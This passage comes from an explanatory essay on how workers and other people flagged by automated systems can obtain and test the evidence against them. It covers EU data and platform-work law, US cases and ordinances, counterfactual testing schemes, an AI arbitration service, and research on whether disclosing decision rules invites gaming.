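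The ruling takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in secrecy. But it may lead to closed review, in which an official reads the material without the worker present. The ruling is also less favorable to workers than the Amsterdam one, because trade secrets can sometimes limit what a company must reveal about its logic.

### Explanations when a human decides

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses the fourth Uber driver's problem. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision seriously affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that employers use to hire, promote or dismiss people, assign work based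 on their behaviour, and monitor their performance.

A driver could therefore learn that the interviewer had relied on a fraud score. But Article 86 gives no right to see the score or the trips it was based on, so she would need Article 15 of the GDPR for those. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The delay covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems, but not Article 86. Workers may therefore have a right to an explanation before it is clear which systems the right covers.

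A second proposal from the same package would amend the GDPR and could be worse for workers. Under the Commission's draft, an organisation could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. A company could argue that a driver who requests his trip records to win back his job is abusing the right in this way, much as Uber argued in a case it lost in 2021. The draft would also make it easier to automate decisions about contracts, by allowing automation even when a human could have made the decision. Both changes need the agreement of Parliament and the member states.

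### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to protect people who work through apps. Official estimates put their number at about 43 million in the EU. Much of the directive concerns whether they count as employees, but it also regulates the software that manages them.

The company must tell a courier by her first working day which of her actions the app monitors and why. It must also tell her what kinds of decisions its software makes or supports, the main factors in those decisions and their relative importance, and the grounds on which it can suspend her. Her representatives receive a more detailed version. The company may not process any data about her emotional state or her private conversations.

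If the software flags her, only a human can decide to restrict, suspend or close her account. The company must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a contact person to discuss them with. She or her representative can then ask for a review, and the company has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the company must correct it or, if that isn't possible, compensate her. It must also take steps to prevent a repeat, which may mean changing the software or switching it off.

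The directive gives representatives far more rights than the GDPR does. At least every two years, the company must evaluate how its automated systems affect workers, and it must involve their representatives. It must also consult the representatives before introducing a system or substantially changing one. They can choose an expert to help them, and a company with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay the expert's reasonable costs. The company must also give workers a private way to contact one another through the app. A union could use it to find the other 30 drivers who had turned off at the junction.

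The courier's written reasons only explain the decision. To see the evidence itself, she can make a request under the GDPR or sue. If she sues, a judge can order the company to disclose any relevant evidence it controls. The order can include confidential material as long as the judge takes measures to protect it, much as the New Jersey appeal court did with Corey Pickett's request for source code. This power is available only in court, but it could matter more than anything else in the directive, because a company can't withhold a record just by calling it a trade secret.

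Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Unions fear that some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*.

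These delays matter because, unlike the GDPR, a directive generally can't be enforced by workers against a private company until their country writes it into national law. A courier in Berlin can already use the GDPR to ask for a copy of her data, but she can't yet use the directive to demand written reasons or a reply within two weeks.

Some countries will also have trouble finding the representatives. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the council has a say over technology that monitors staff. But according to Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*, the Federal Labour Court held in January 2026 that a delivery area run entirely through an app isn't an establishment that can have its own works council. Irish companies often don't recognise unions, and if there are no representatives, the company can inform the workers directly. Each courier would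 then receive a description of the software and have to work out alone what to do with it.

### American unions, teachers and couriers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15, so employees there have relied more on unions. Federal labour law requires an employer to give a union the information it needs to negotiate or pursue a grievance. For example, a union representing warehouse staff could ask for the productivity records behind a series of dismissals.

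The Supreme Court limited this right in *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979). An electricity company had turned down its own employees for a job because they hadn't passed its aptitude tests. Their union wanted the test questions, the answer sheets and each person's score. The company offered to show the tests and answers to a psychologist of the union's choice, but it wouldn't give them to the union because a leak would ruin the tests. It would release scores with names attached only if the employees consented.

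The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the law, ordered the company to hand over the material. The Supreme Court sided with the company, five votes to four. It thought that the order did too little to keep the tests secret and that the company's demand for consent was reasonable.

The company's offer was reasonable, because a psychologist could probably judge the tests better than a union official. The Platform Work Directive also relies on experts. But an expert may not know the job, and a union official who does might spot a question unrelated to it. The consent rule is easier to defend, because some employees won't want their union to know that they failed. Most app drivers can't rely on union requests, because companies treat them as independent contractors, whom the law doesn't cover.

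Public employees can sometimes rely instead on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take away a job without due process if the employee is legally entitled to it. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has improved her pupils' test results. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS treated the program as a trade secret, and even the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce their scores.

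In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith refused to throw out the teachers' claim of unfair treatment, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He was also troubled that the district wouldn't promptly correct mistakes. A teacher's score depended partly on the results of other teachers' pupils, so correcting one mistake meant rerunning the whole analysis and possibly changing everyone's score. The district had told teachers that this would be costly.

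The judge didn't think SAS had to give up its secrets. If the district couldn't let teachers check the scores, it could stop using them to dismiss people. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. This is a neat solution to the trade-secret dispute that defeated Loomis and Chubbs, because the company keeps its code but the employer can't rely on an unverifiable score. But the constitutional rule doesn't bind private employers such as Uber.

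Seattle has gone further for couriers and other app workers. Its App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, which took effect in January 2025, generally requires a company to give 14 days' notice before deactivating a worker, unless it alleges egregious misconduct. The company must give the worker the records it relied on, including the date, time and place of each incident and a copy of the evidence, and someone at the company must certify that the records are accurate. The company can conceal a customer's identity if disclosure could endanger the customer.

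That information would have let many of the New York drivers whom Uber and Lyft cut off over unspecified "customer complaints" answer those complaints. Seattle's rule comes closer to full disclosure than anything in the GDPR or the directive, because workers get the records without having to request them, join a union or sue. If a company fails to keep the records the ordinance requires, the city presumes that the company broke the law unless it can prove otherwise. Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart challenged parts of the ordinance as a violation of their freedom of speech, but the federal courts declined to suspend it.

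In 2025, California's legislature passed a broader bill, Senate Bill 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. It would also have let workers obtain up to a year of the data about them that the software had mainly used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a new bill on automated discipline, Senate Bill 947, early in 2026.

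California workers will get some of these rights anyway from the state's privacy regulations. From January 2027, larger businesses that let software make significant decisions, such as dismissals, must explain on request how they used it and what logic it applied. The regulations let businesses withhold trade secrets, though, and don't include the European requirement to show the disputed material to an authority.

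### Files that workers can't use

Workers who get their data may still not be able to do much with it. In *Data Laws at Work*, Dubal (2025) uses the Amsterdam cases to argue that transparency is the wrong goal. The drivers won nearly everything they could have hoped for, but they couldn't use the information to systematically improve how the companies paid or dismissed people.

Dubal gives two reasons. The first is that European data laws treat a worker like a consumer, who can read a privacy notice and take her business elsewhere. But an employee has to do what her employer tells her, and a low-paid one seldom has the money or technical knowledge to find out whether the company is obeying the law. Dubal also thinks that the software creates harms that existing employment law doesn't forbid. If an app offers a driver lower fares because she tends to accept them, she may have no legal claim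 even if she learns the reason.

The second reason is particularly strong when a system ranks workers against one another. Houston's teachers couldn't have checked their scores from their own pupils' results, and a driver can't tell from his own trips why he fell to the bottom tenth of drivers in his city. A union could recover some of the missing information by pooling workers' files. But if 500 of a city's 5,000 drivers sent in their files, the union could only roughly estimate the ranking.

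People can also successfully challenge a decision without getting their file. Simet and Bacciarelli report on a survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those had later been cleared of wrongdoing, though Texas has nothing like Article 15. The survey doesn't show how many of the others were innocent, or how much income people lost before the company reversed its decision.

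Data requests have led to larger changes when an organisation took them up. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped French drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work. More than 170 drivers then complained to the French regulator in 2020 through a human rights association, according to CNIL. The complaint led the Dutch authority to fine Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and later €825 million. The European Data Protection Board says that Uber has stopped the violations.

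Uber calls the larger fine disproportionate and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number doesn't include the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which Uber describes as usually brief. The drivers waited six years and the fine won't go to them, though PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation. So the strategy can change how a company treats future drivers, but it is a poor way for a suspended driver to get back to work.

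The same group tried data requests in a much harder setting. Content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria review disturbing posts for outsourcing companies hired by large technology firms. They had signed strict confidentiality agreements but never received copies, so they couldn't check what they had promised to keep secret. PersonalData.io and the African Content Moderators Union sent requests under the GDPR, arguing that it applied because the companies transferred personal data to or from Europe.

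In four cases, the companies handed over documents that included employment contracts and confidentiality agreements. Tighanimine and colleagues note that employers return different records because they disagree about which ones count as personal data. Four cases are too few to show how often this would work, but the moderators did find a use for what they received. This was partly because anyone can read a contract, while a log of a moderator's accuracy scores would have been harder to use, and partly because a union and a group of researchers were there to compare the documents.

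Dubal would rather ban the harmful practices than explain them. The Platform Work Directive already bans some to an extent by requiring a human to decide on suspensions, and some of the campaigners behind the Amsterdam cases are also moving towards seeking bans. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* describes a collective claim that Uber's automated systems for setting drivers' pay and allocating rides break Article 22. If the claim succeeds, Uber may have to change those systems, whether or not any driver understands how they work.

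A ban would work better for pay disputes than for accusations of fraud. A driver can benefit from a ban on algorithmic fare cuts without seeing the algorithm. But if a manager dismisses him for fraud, as the law allows, he still needs to know which trips the manager counted against him.

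## The case for letting the accused test the system

A driver who knows which trips counted against him can check whether he made them and whether the recorded routes are right. He still can't tell whether the software evaluated them sensibly. It might have cleared him if one trip had started two minutes later, and the simplest way to find out is to change the time and run the software again.

Supporters of counterfactual testing argue that neither an explanation nor a file can replace it. The company writes the explanation, and the file shows what went into the system but not how the system responded to it. Testing also avoids much of the dispute over trade secrets, since a person can discover that a program marks her down for her age without reading its code.

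The idea is older than the software. Stewart points out that since the Fair Housing Act of 1968, testers have sent American landlords pairs of applications that differ only in a trait such as race. A landlord who accepts one and rejects the other needs to explain the difference, whatever reason he gave at the time.

### Fifty queries

Under Stewart's scheme, a person could ask to test a system if an algorithm had played a material part in a decision against her, even if a human made the final choice. She would have 30 days to ask. The organisation would then let her submit altered versions of her case to a separate copy of the system, which would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank for each. She wouldn't see the model's internals, its training data or anyone else's information.

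The copy has to be the version used to judge her, because a later one may have fixed the fault or introduced another. If the organisation hasn't kept the old version, the reviewer presumes in her favour. Similarly, when a party loses evidence it should have preserved, courts may draw an *adverse inference*, assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party.

She gets 50 queries for each decision. A standard set of tests for race, gender, age and disability would take 10 to 15 of them, and she could use the rest to test her own suspicions, such as whether a gap year counted against her. The limit is meant to stop people from mapping the system. Stewart also suggests a cap of 10 queries a month across all of a person's applications, which is hard to reconcile with the 50, since she would need five months to use them.

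Any one of four results would give her grounds for an appeal.

| Result | What it takes | Stewart's example |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome changes | A rejection becomes an acceptance, or the reverse | A score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, past a threshold of 0.60 |
| A large shift | Her rank moves by more than 15 percentile points | A new name lifts an applicant from the 23rd percentile to the 41st |
| A smaller shift near the line | She is within 10 percentile points of the threshold and moves by more than 5 | An applicant drops from the 56th percentile to the 48th, with the threshold at the 60th |
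| A pattern | At least three changes fit a known kind of discrimination | Terms that suggest an older applicant keep lowering the score |

On appeal, an independent adjudicator would decide whether her change should have made no difference and, if so, whether the organisation has a legitimate reason for treating the two versions differently. The organisation would have to supply that reason and keep logs of the process for three years, and the burden of proof would shift to it if evidence were missing. It might reply that a human reached the same conclusion independently. Stewart answers that if the score influenced the human, the organisation must explain why the score was so sensitive, and if it didn't, the organisation should explain why it uses the software at all.

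### Maria's application

Stewart illustrates the scheme with Maria, an imaginary 58-year-old who applies for a senior engineering job. The screening software scores her at 0.42, and she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Replacing "25 years" of enterprise experience with "extensive" full-stack experience gives 0.64, and swapping two older technologies on her CV for newer ones gives 0.69. Changing her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon gives 0.58, still a rejection.

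The graduation year is the best evidence, because it has little bearing on whether Maria can do the job. But an applicant with 25 years' experience who graduated in 2011 would have started work long before finishing university, and the software may have reacted to that odd combination. Maria could check by deleting the year. The new name changed both her apparent sex and her apparent ethnicity, so she would need more queries to separate their effects. Changing the technologies proves much less, since an employer may have a good reason to prefer someone who knows the newer ones.

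Stewart accepts that people will argue about which changes ought to be irrelevant, and leaves that to the adjudicator. But his thresholds may be too easy to meet. He estimates that about 8% of changes would trigger a review even if the threshold for a large shift were 20 percentile points instead of 15. If each change had an independent 8% chance, someone who tried 15 of them would have a 71% chance of at least one hit, and someone who used all 50 queries would have a 98% chance. Noise alone could also reach the 5-point threshold. Stewart roughly estimates, from informal testing, that scores vary by 2 to 5 points even when the meaning of the input stays the same. A sensible tester would first resubmit her original application several times to see how much the score moves by itself.

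### Enough to reopen a case, or enough to reverse it

A threshold that is easy to meet matters less if meeting it only leads to a review. Huang and Grote distinguish between two standards. Evidence meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the *overturn standard* if it justifies changing the decision. Their definition of contestability requires only enough information to meet the triggering standard.

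A changed score will often meet only the lower standard. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out the reason formally. Suppose a bank's software rejects one loan applicant and accepts another who is almost identical. If the two deserved the same treatment, the software made a mistake, but the mistake may have been to accept the second applicant. Most models make some errors, and the first applicant has learned only that there is one somewhere near her own case.

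This objection doesn't undermine Maria's complaint that her age counted at all, because she doesn't need to show that 0.71 is the right score. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. The objection is more serious for someone accused of breaking a rule. Suppose an AI-writing detector gives a student's essay 84%, and the score falls to 30% when she rewords one sentence. She has shown that the detector is fragile but not that she wrote the essay. That should be enough to clear her if the university has to prove its case and has only the score, but not if she has to prove her innocence, as at Australian Catholic University.

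### Three ways to be wrong about someone

Freiesleben and colleagues describe a decision as a comparison between a probability and a threshold. If *p(x)* is the true probability that someone with the facts *x* broke the rule, and *τ* is the threshold, the system should flag her only when *p(x)* is greater than *τ*. In practice, the system has only an estimate of the probability and a record of the facts, and either may be wrong. The facts may also leave out something important.

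One proposal is for organisations to expose bad estimates by revealing how often equally good models disagree about a person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so a company could train 100 models that are about equally accurate overall. Suppose 70 of them would flag a certain driver and 30 would clear him. Only one answer is correct, so at least 30 of the models are wrong about him, and one picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

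The paper treats such disagreement as a possible ground for reversal, but the disagreement doesn't mean the driver's flag has a 30% chance of being wrong. If he was flagged correctly, the 30 models that would have cleared him are wrong. Disagreement is a good reason for a human to review the flag, but only a weak one for reversing it without that review.

To address errors in the record, people would see the data the system held about them and could run a limited number of queries with corrected values. Huang and Grote show why people need both. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank shows her the record, she can spot the mistake and then use a query to find out whether the right ratio would have got her the mortgage.

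People should be able to add information that the system has left out. A student accused of cheating could submit drafts or a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it perfectly. Real reviewers don't use information perfectly, and a guilty student can fake a draft. The paper assumes that both sides want the correct decision, which is often untrue in disputes over flags. It leaves open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate in such cases.

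Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already support all these requests. A person's right under Article 22 to give their side could include submitting new information. The right to an explanation could cover anything that helps a person understand the decision, including test queries and figures on how often models disagree. They also cite Recital 71, an introductory passage of the law under which organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors.

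This reading is plausible but ambitious. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling stopped short of letting people choose the changes themselves. Stewart's scheme, unlike Article 22, would also cover decisions in which a human plays a real part. The paper concedes that its proposals could be expensive and expose company secrets, but replies that an organisation that can't support a proper challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

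### Where testing works badly

Counterfactual testing suits a system that calculates a score from stated inputs, such as a CV or a loan application. It is much less useful when the two sides disagree about what happened. Suppose an app flags a courier for marking a parcel as delivered without going to the address, because his GPS trace stops 400 metres away. He could test the system by moving the trace to the customer's door, and the flag would disappear, but everyone already knew that his location mattered. He needs evidence that he went to the door, such as a photograph of the parcel on the step or the customer's doorbell footage.

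A test could still help him in a closer case. If the trace stopped 30 metres away and moving it by 10 metres cleared him, he could argue that the app relied on a difference smaller than his phone's GPS error. This might be enough to trigger a review, but it wouldn't prove he was at the door.

Stewart's thresholds also cover only changes in the output, but sometimes the fault is that the output doesn't change. Michigan's unemployment agency averaged people's wages over a whole quarter. A woman testing that calculation could have moved all her earnings into the weeks before she lost her job, and the result would still have been an accusation of hiding income. That unchanged result would have revealed the mistake immediately, but it meets none of the four thresholds.

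The accused also has to know what to test. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled jobs after scoring badly on personality tests. He may not have realised that his condition was relevant to them. A program might also treat white women and black men fairly but not black women, so a tester has to try combinations of traits. Four traits have 15 combinations, which fits Stewart's budget, but six have 63. Huang and Grote would provide case workers who know the system and have seen similar disputes. They accept a limit on queries, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

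An organisation could also cheat. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. An employer could similarly make the test copy ignore names and graduation years while the live system kept using them. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests with unusual changes, and that organisations log any difference between test and live processing and pay penalties if caught cheating. The logs would again belong to the organisation, so the unannounced tests are probably the better safeguard. Housing testers have an advantage here because the landlord doesn't know they are testing him.

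Many people accused by monitors couldn't run their own tests anyway. Stewart's exception for fraud detection leaves the testing to licensed representatives, so it would exclude Camille Hanson and the Uber drivers accused of needless detours.

### Checking the machine's reading first

People could also check how a machine has understood their case before anyone decides it. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes since November 2025. Both sides must agree to use it, and they submit only documents.

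The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes two points at which the parties can check the AI's work. The AI first summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then summarises the whole case, including the key issues and a timeline, and the parties can send comments on this to a human arbitrator. After that, the AI analyses the issues and drafts a decision, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite, but the parties never see the analysis or the draft.

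A builder could therefore notice that the AI had overlooked an email in which the client approved extra work. If the AI summarised the email correctly but gave it too little weight, the builder would have to rely on the human arbitrator to notice the mistake. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties can ask for corrections within 10 business days after the decision, but only to clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

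Nobody can yet say how many mistakes the parties will catch. The system had issued no decisions by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). But the step would be easy to copy. Before banning Hanson, Meta could have sent her the post and its interpretation, for example that she was advertising a course that didn't exist, and she could have replied with a list of her students. In an emergency, a platform could suspend the account first and send its interpretation immediately afterwards.

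Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. A dismissed worker could then correct the AI's summary of her evidence. But both arbitrators consider only what the parties submit, and the current rules give neither side a way to make the other hand over documents. If her employer had logs and chose not to submit them, she would have no chance to correct them.

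## The case for withholding evidence

Banks, police forces, platforms and fraud investigators often argue that some evidence should stay with whoever collected it. An employer that keeps its logs out of an arbitration may be protecting the colleague who complained, though it may also be hiding a mistake. Disclosure can harm people who take no part in the accused's appeal, such as the witness who reported a fraudster and the customers he would cheat next. It also can't be undone, whereas a monitoring body that withholds a record can still release it later.

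### What secrecy protects

The most common argument is that disclosure teaches people to evade the monitor. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Anyone can look up this threshold, so some people with dirty money make several deposits of $9,000. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime, and banks look for patterns that suggest it. If a bank told each customer which pattern had given him away, the next customer would use a different one. This reason for secrecy lasts as long as the bank looks for the pattern, which can be longer than the customer's case. It ends when the method is retired, so a platform has little reason to hide the settings of a spam filter it stopped using three years ago.

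Disclosure can also put people in danger. Suppose a passenger reports that a driver groped her, and the app suspends him. He picked her up at home, so he could find her again if the app told him which trip the complaint was about. But an innocent driver needs to know which trip it was to defend himself. The danger doesn't end with the case, and may be greatest just after the driver loses his job. Other users' privacy was a reasonable concern in YouTube's dealings with the Appeals Centre. That concern doesn't end at any set time either, though those users can consent to disclosure.

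A warning can ruin an investigation. If a British bank suspects that a café is laundering drug money, it must report this to the National Crime Agency. An owner who learned of the report could empty the account and shred his books, so bank staff commit a crime if they tell him about it and this is likely to harm an investigation. An innocent owner may therefore find that his card has stopped working and nobody at the bank will say why. This secrecy should be temporary, because once the police have charged the owner or dropped the case, there is usually no investigation left to harm. British law roughly works this way, since the offence depends on likely harm to an investigation, but the American ban on telling customers about such reports has no end date.

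A vendor may spend millions working out which signals indicate a stolen credit card, and a rival that obtained the list could sell the same product without doing the research. Trade secrets last as long as they are worth something to a competitor, and this list loses value as criminals change their methods. Courts have disagreed about whether defendants in criminal cases can see source code, but much of what an accused person wants isn't a trade secret. A competitor could learn almost nothing about Uber's software from one driver's GPS trace, for example.

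Some material is illegal to hand over. If a platform bans a man for uploading an image of child sexual abuse, it can't email him a copy, because sending and possessing it are both crimes. This reason for withholding evidence never expires, but it applies only to the image. The platform could still tell him when someone uploaded the file and from which device, which he needs to know if he was hacked. In US federal prosecutions, the image stays with the government or the court, but the defence can inspect it there. And if the picture showed two 21-year-olds in bikini tops, as Lucia suspects it did in her case, sharing it was legal.

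All five reasons can be genuine, but the monitoring body is a poor judge of when they apply. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats organisations that make automated decisions as the public's agents, which may put their own interests ahead of the public's. An organisation with a careless monitor has more to hide than one with a good monitor, and it can cite gaming and trade secrets just as easily.

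They suggest that organisations start by publishing error rates and outcomes for different groups, which they can do without helping anyone game the system. If outcomes differed greatly between groups, or the system made far more mistakes in one direction than the other, the organisation would have to disclose more or justify its secrecy. Suppose a platform's fraud monitor rarely misses a fraudster but bans thousands of innocent sellers. The platform may have chosen that balance because fraud costs it money, while the bans hurt the sellers.

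### Whether a published rule helps people evade it

Computer scientists study evasion under the name *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school admitted children based on the number of books their parents own, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody would read.

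They model this as a game in which a designer publishes a rule, *f*, for accepting or rejecting people. A person with features *x*, such as the number of books at home, can change them to *y* at a cost *c(x, y)*. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes his features only if this gets him accepted and costs less than 2. The designer anticipates this and picks the rule that will make the most correct decisions after everyone has reacted. A decision is correct if it fits the person as he was before he changed anything.

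Suppose an online marketplace flags sellers with too few sales as likely fraudsters. It has 50 fraudsters with 20 sales each, 100 honest newcomers with 35 each, and 900 established sellers with at least 60 each. Avoiding a flag is worth $100 to each seller, and each extra sale costs $4, whether the seller fakes it or attracts a real customer with a discount.

If the threshold is 30 and nobody knows it, the marketplace makes no mistakes. If it publishes that threshold, each fraudster fakes 10 sales for $40 and escapes. The marketplace can prevent this by publishing a threshold of 45. A fraudster would then need 25 more sales, which would cost $100 and leave him no better off. A newcomer needs only 10 more, so she spends $40 and passes. But if the marketplace secretly sets the threshold at 45 while everyone believes it is 30, the newcomers do nothing because they think they are safe, and the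 marketplace flags all of them.

| Threshold | Fraudsters who escape | Honest sellers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30, secret | 0 | 0 |
| 30, published | 50 | 0 |
| 45, published | 0 | 0 |
| 45, secret | 0 | 100 |

A secret threshold of 30 is the best rule here, since the published threshold of 45 costs the newcomers $4,000 in total. But the threshold of 30 works only while it stays secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. They hope that rules designed for publication will sometimes do about as well as secret ones, but accept that secrecy may be necessary in others.

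*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies the situation in the last row of the table, where a company designs its rule to withstand gaming by people who know it, but then keeps it secret. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the company's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. If the price is positive, the company would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

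Researchers measured the effect of keeping a lending rule secret, using data on 20,222 loans from the lending site Prosper and six features that an applicant could change, such as the amount requested. Simulated applicants looked at a sample of other people's applications and results, guessed the rule, and changed their own features accordingly. Secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few examples, and by about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096. With the smallest samples, the lender turned down roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a published rule.

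Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's social network to see what individual users might have learned from the people they knew. One woman would have got her loan if she had left her application alone. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged its rule for approving loans, changed her application and got turned down.

This is a good argument against raising the bar to allow for gaming and then hiding the bar, but it doesn't prove that secrecy always backfires. The study simulated applicants' responses rather than observing real borrowers. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the price of opacity was negative, because people's wrong guesses about the rule happened to correct the company's mistakes. A company that could predict those guesses could allow for them in its rule.

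Results from other models are similarly mixed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, found a broad set of conditions under which a company gains by publishing its algorithm, sometimes because its predictions become more accurate, though the people it judges don't always gain. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers repeated decisions in which people can't see the current rule and react to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can then raise the worst-case limit on the designer's mistakes severalfold, though actual mistakes may be fewer. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study of ride-hailing with AI agents in the role of drivers, found that the effect of disclosing a rule depended on how the company dispatched its cars.

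### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested disclosure on real people. More than 1,500 Kenyans installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as local lenders' apps do to calculate credit scores. In some weeks the researchers paid people to change a single behaviour, to measure how easily they could change it. The number of texts people sent responded to payment 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours did.

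In the main test, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly chose who knew only the target and the reward, and who also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn by behaving differently. One formula in the study's online appendix (2026) paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

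The researchers also randomly assigned people to a standard rule, which ignored gaming, or a robust rule, which accounted for it by relying less on behaviour that was easy to fake. They measured error as the typical gap between what the rule paid someone and what it should have paid them based on their real characteristics.

| Rule | Typical error | Compared with the secret standard rule |
|---|---|---|
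| Standard, secret | $3.78 | |
| Standard, disclosed | $4.64 | 23% higher |
| Robust, disclosed | $4.13 | 9.3% higher |

Disclosure made the decisions worse, but designing the rule with disclosure in mind removed more than half of the damage. The estimates are fairly imprecise. The estimated loss of 9.3% has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

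Among people who saw the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% among those who had to guess. The researchers' model had predicted that disclosing the standard rule would raise the error to $7.78, but the actual damage was far smaller. Companies that rely on their own predictions of gaming may also overestimate the damage.

Applying the 9.3% to a fraud monitor would be wrong. The app was already bad at guessing, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in people's incomes. The participants had a week, a small reward and a formula with at most three inputs. A professional fraudster has more time and more to gain, but also risks punishment, whereas the researchers openly paid people to fool the app.

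### The rule and the record

The loan simulations and the Kenyan experiment are both about knowing the general rule before acting. A driver who asks which trips led to his suspension wants a record of trips he can no longer change. None of these researchers gave people the evidence behind a past decision and then watched what they did next, so their results are weak support for refusing a driver his own file.

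A record can still reveal part of the rule, especially when people pool their records. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA. Suspended drivers could do the same and discover, for example, that the third detour in a week triggers a flag. Their estimate would probably be rough, since the simulated loan applicants still misjudged the rule after seeing thousands of examples. Uber could reduce the risk by releasing the trips without the score or the threshold. But disclosing the record is sometimes more dangerous than disclosing the rule. If the police disclose a recording that an informant secretly made while alone with a suspect, the suspect will know who the informant was.

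The risk of disclosure also depends on what the rule measures. If a platform announces that it bans threats, a user can avoid the ban by not threatening anyone, which is what the platform wants. Cofone and Strandburg don't count this as gaming, a word they reserve for socially undesirable behaviour that earns someone an outcome he doesn't deserve. But if the platform announces that it bans accounts that log in from four countries in a week, a fraudster can stop at three and continue the fraud. Some warning signs are impractical to remove. Hardt and colleagues, who tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, note that a spammer can remove a link to malware from his message, but then the message no longer serves its purpose.

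The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for thresholds and indirect warning signs, and weakest for the post, trip or payment that led to the flag.

### Letting someone else see the evidence

A court or company with a good reason for secrecy can still disclose something. A *protective order* lets certain people, usually lawyers and experts, see the material but forbids them to share it. This suits source code, as in Corey Pickett's case, because most defendants couldn't interpret the code. It works badly for facts about the defendant's own life. If a lawyer can't show her client his location history, she may never learn that he spent four minutes at a petrol station arguing with a cashier. It also works badly for someone appealing against an Instagram ban, who usually has no lawyer to review the evidence.

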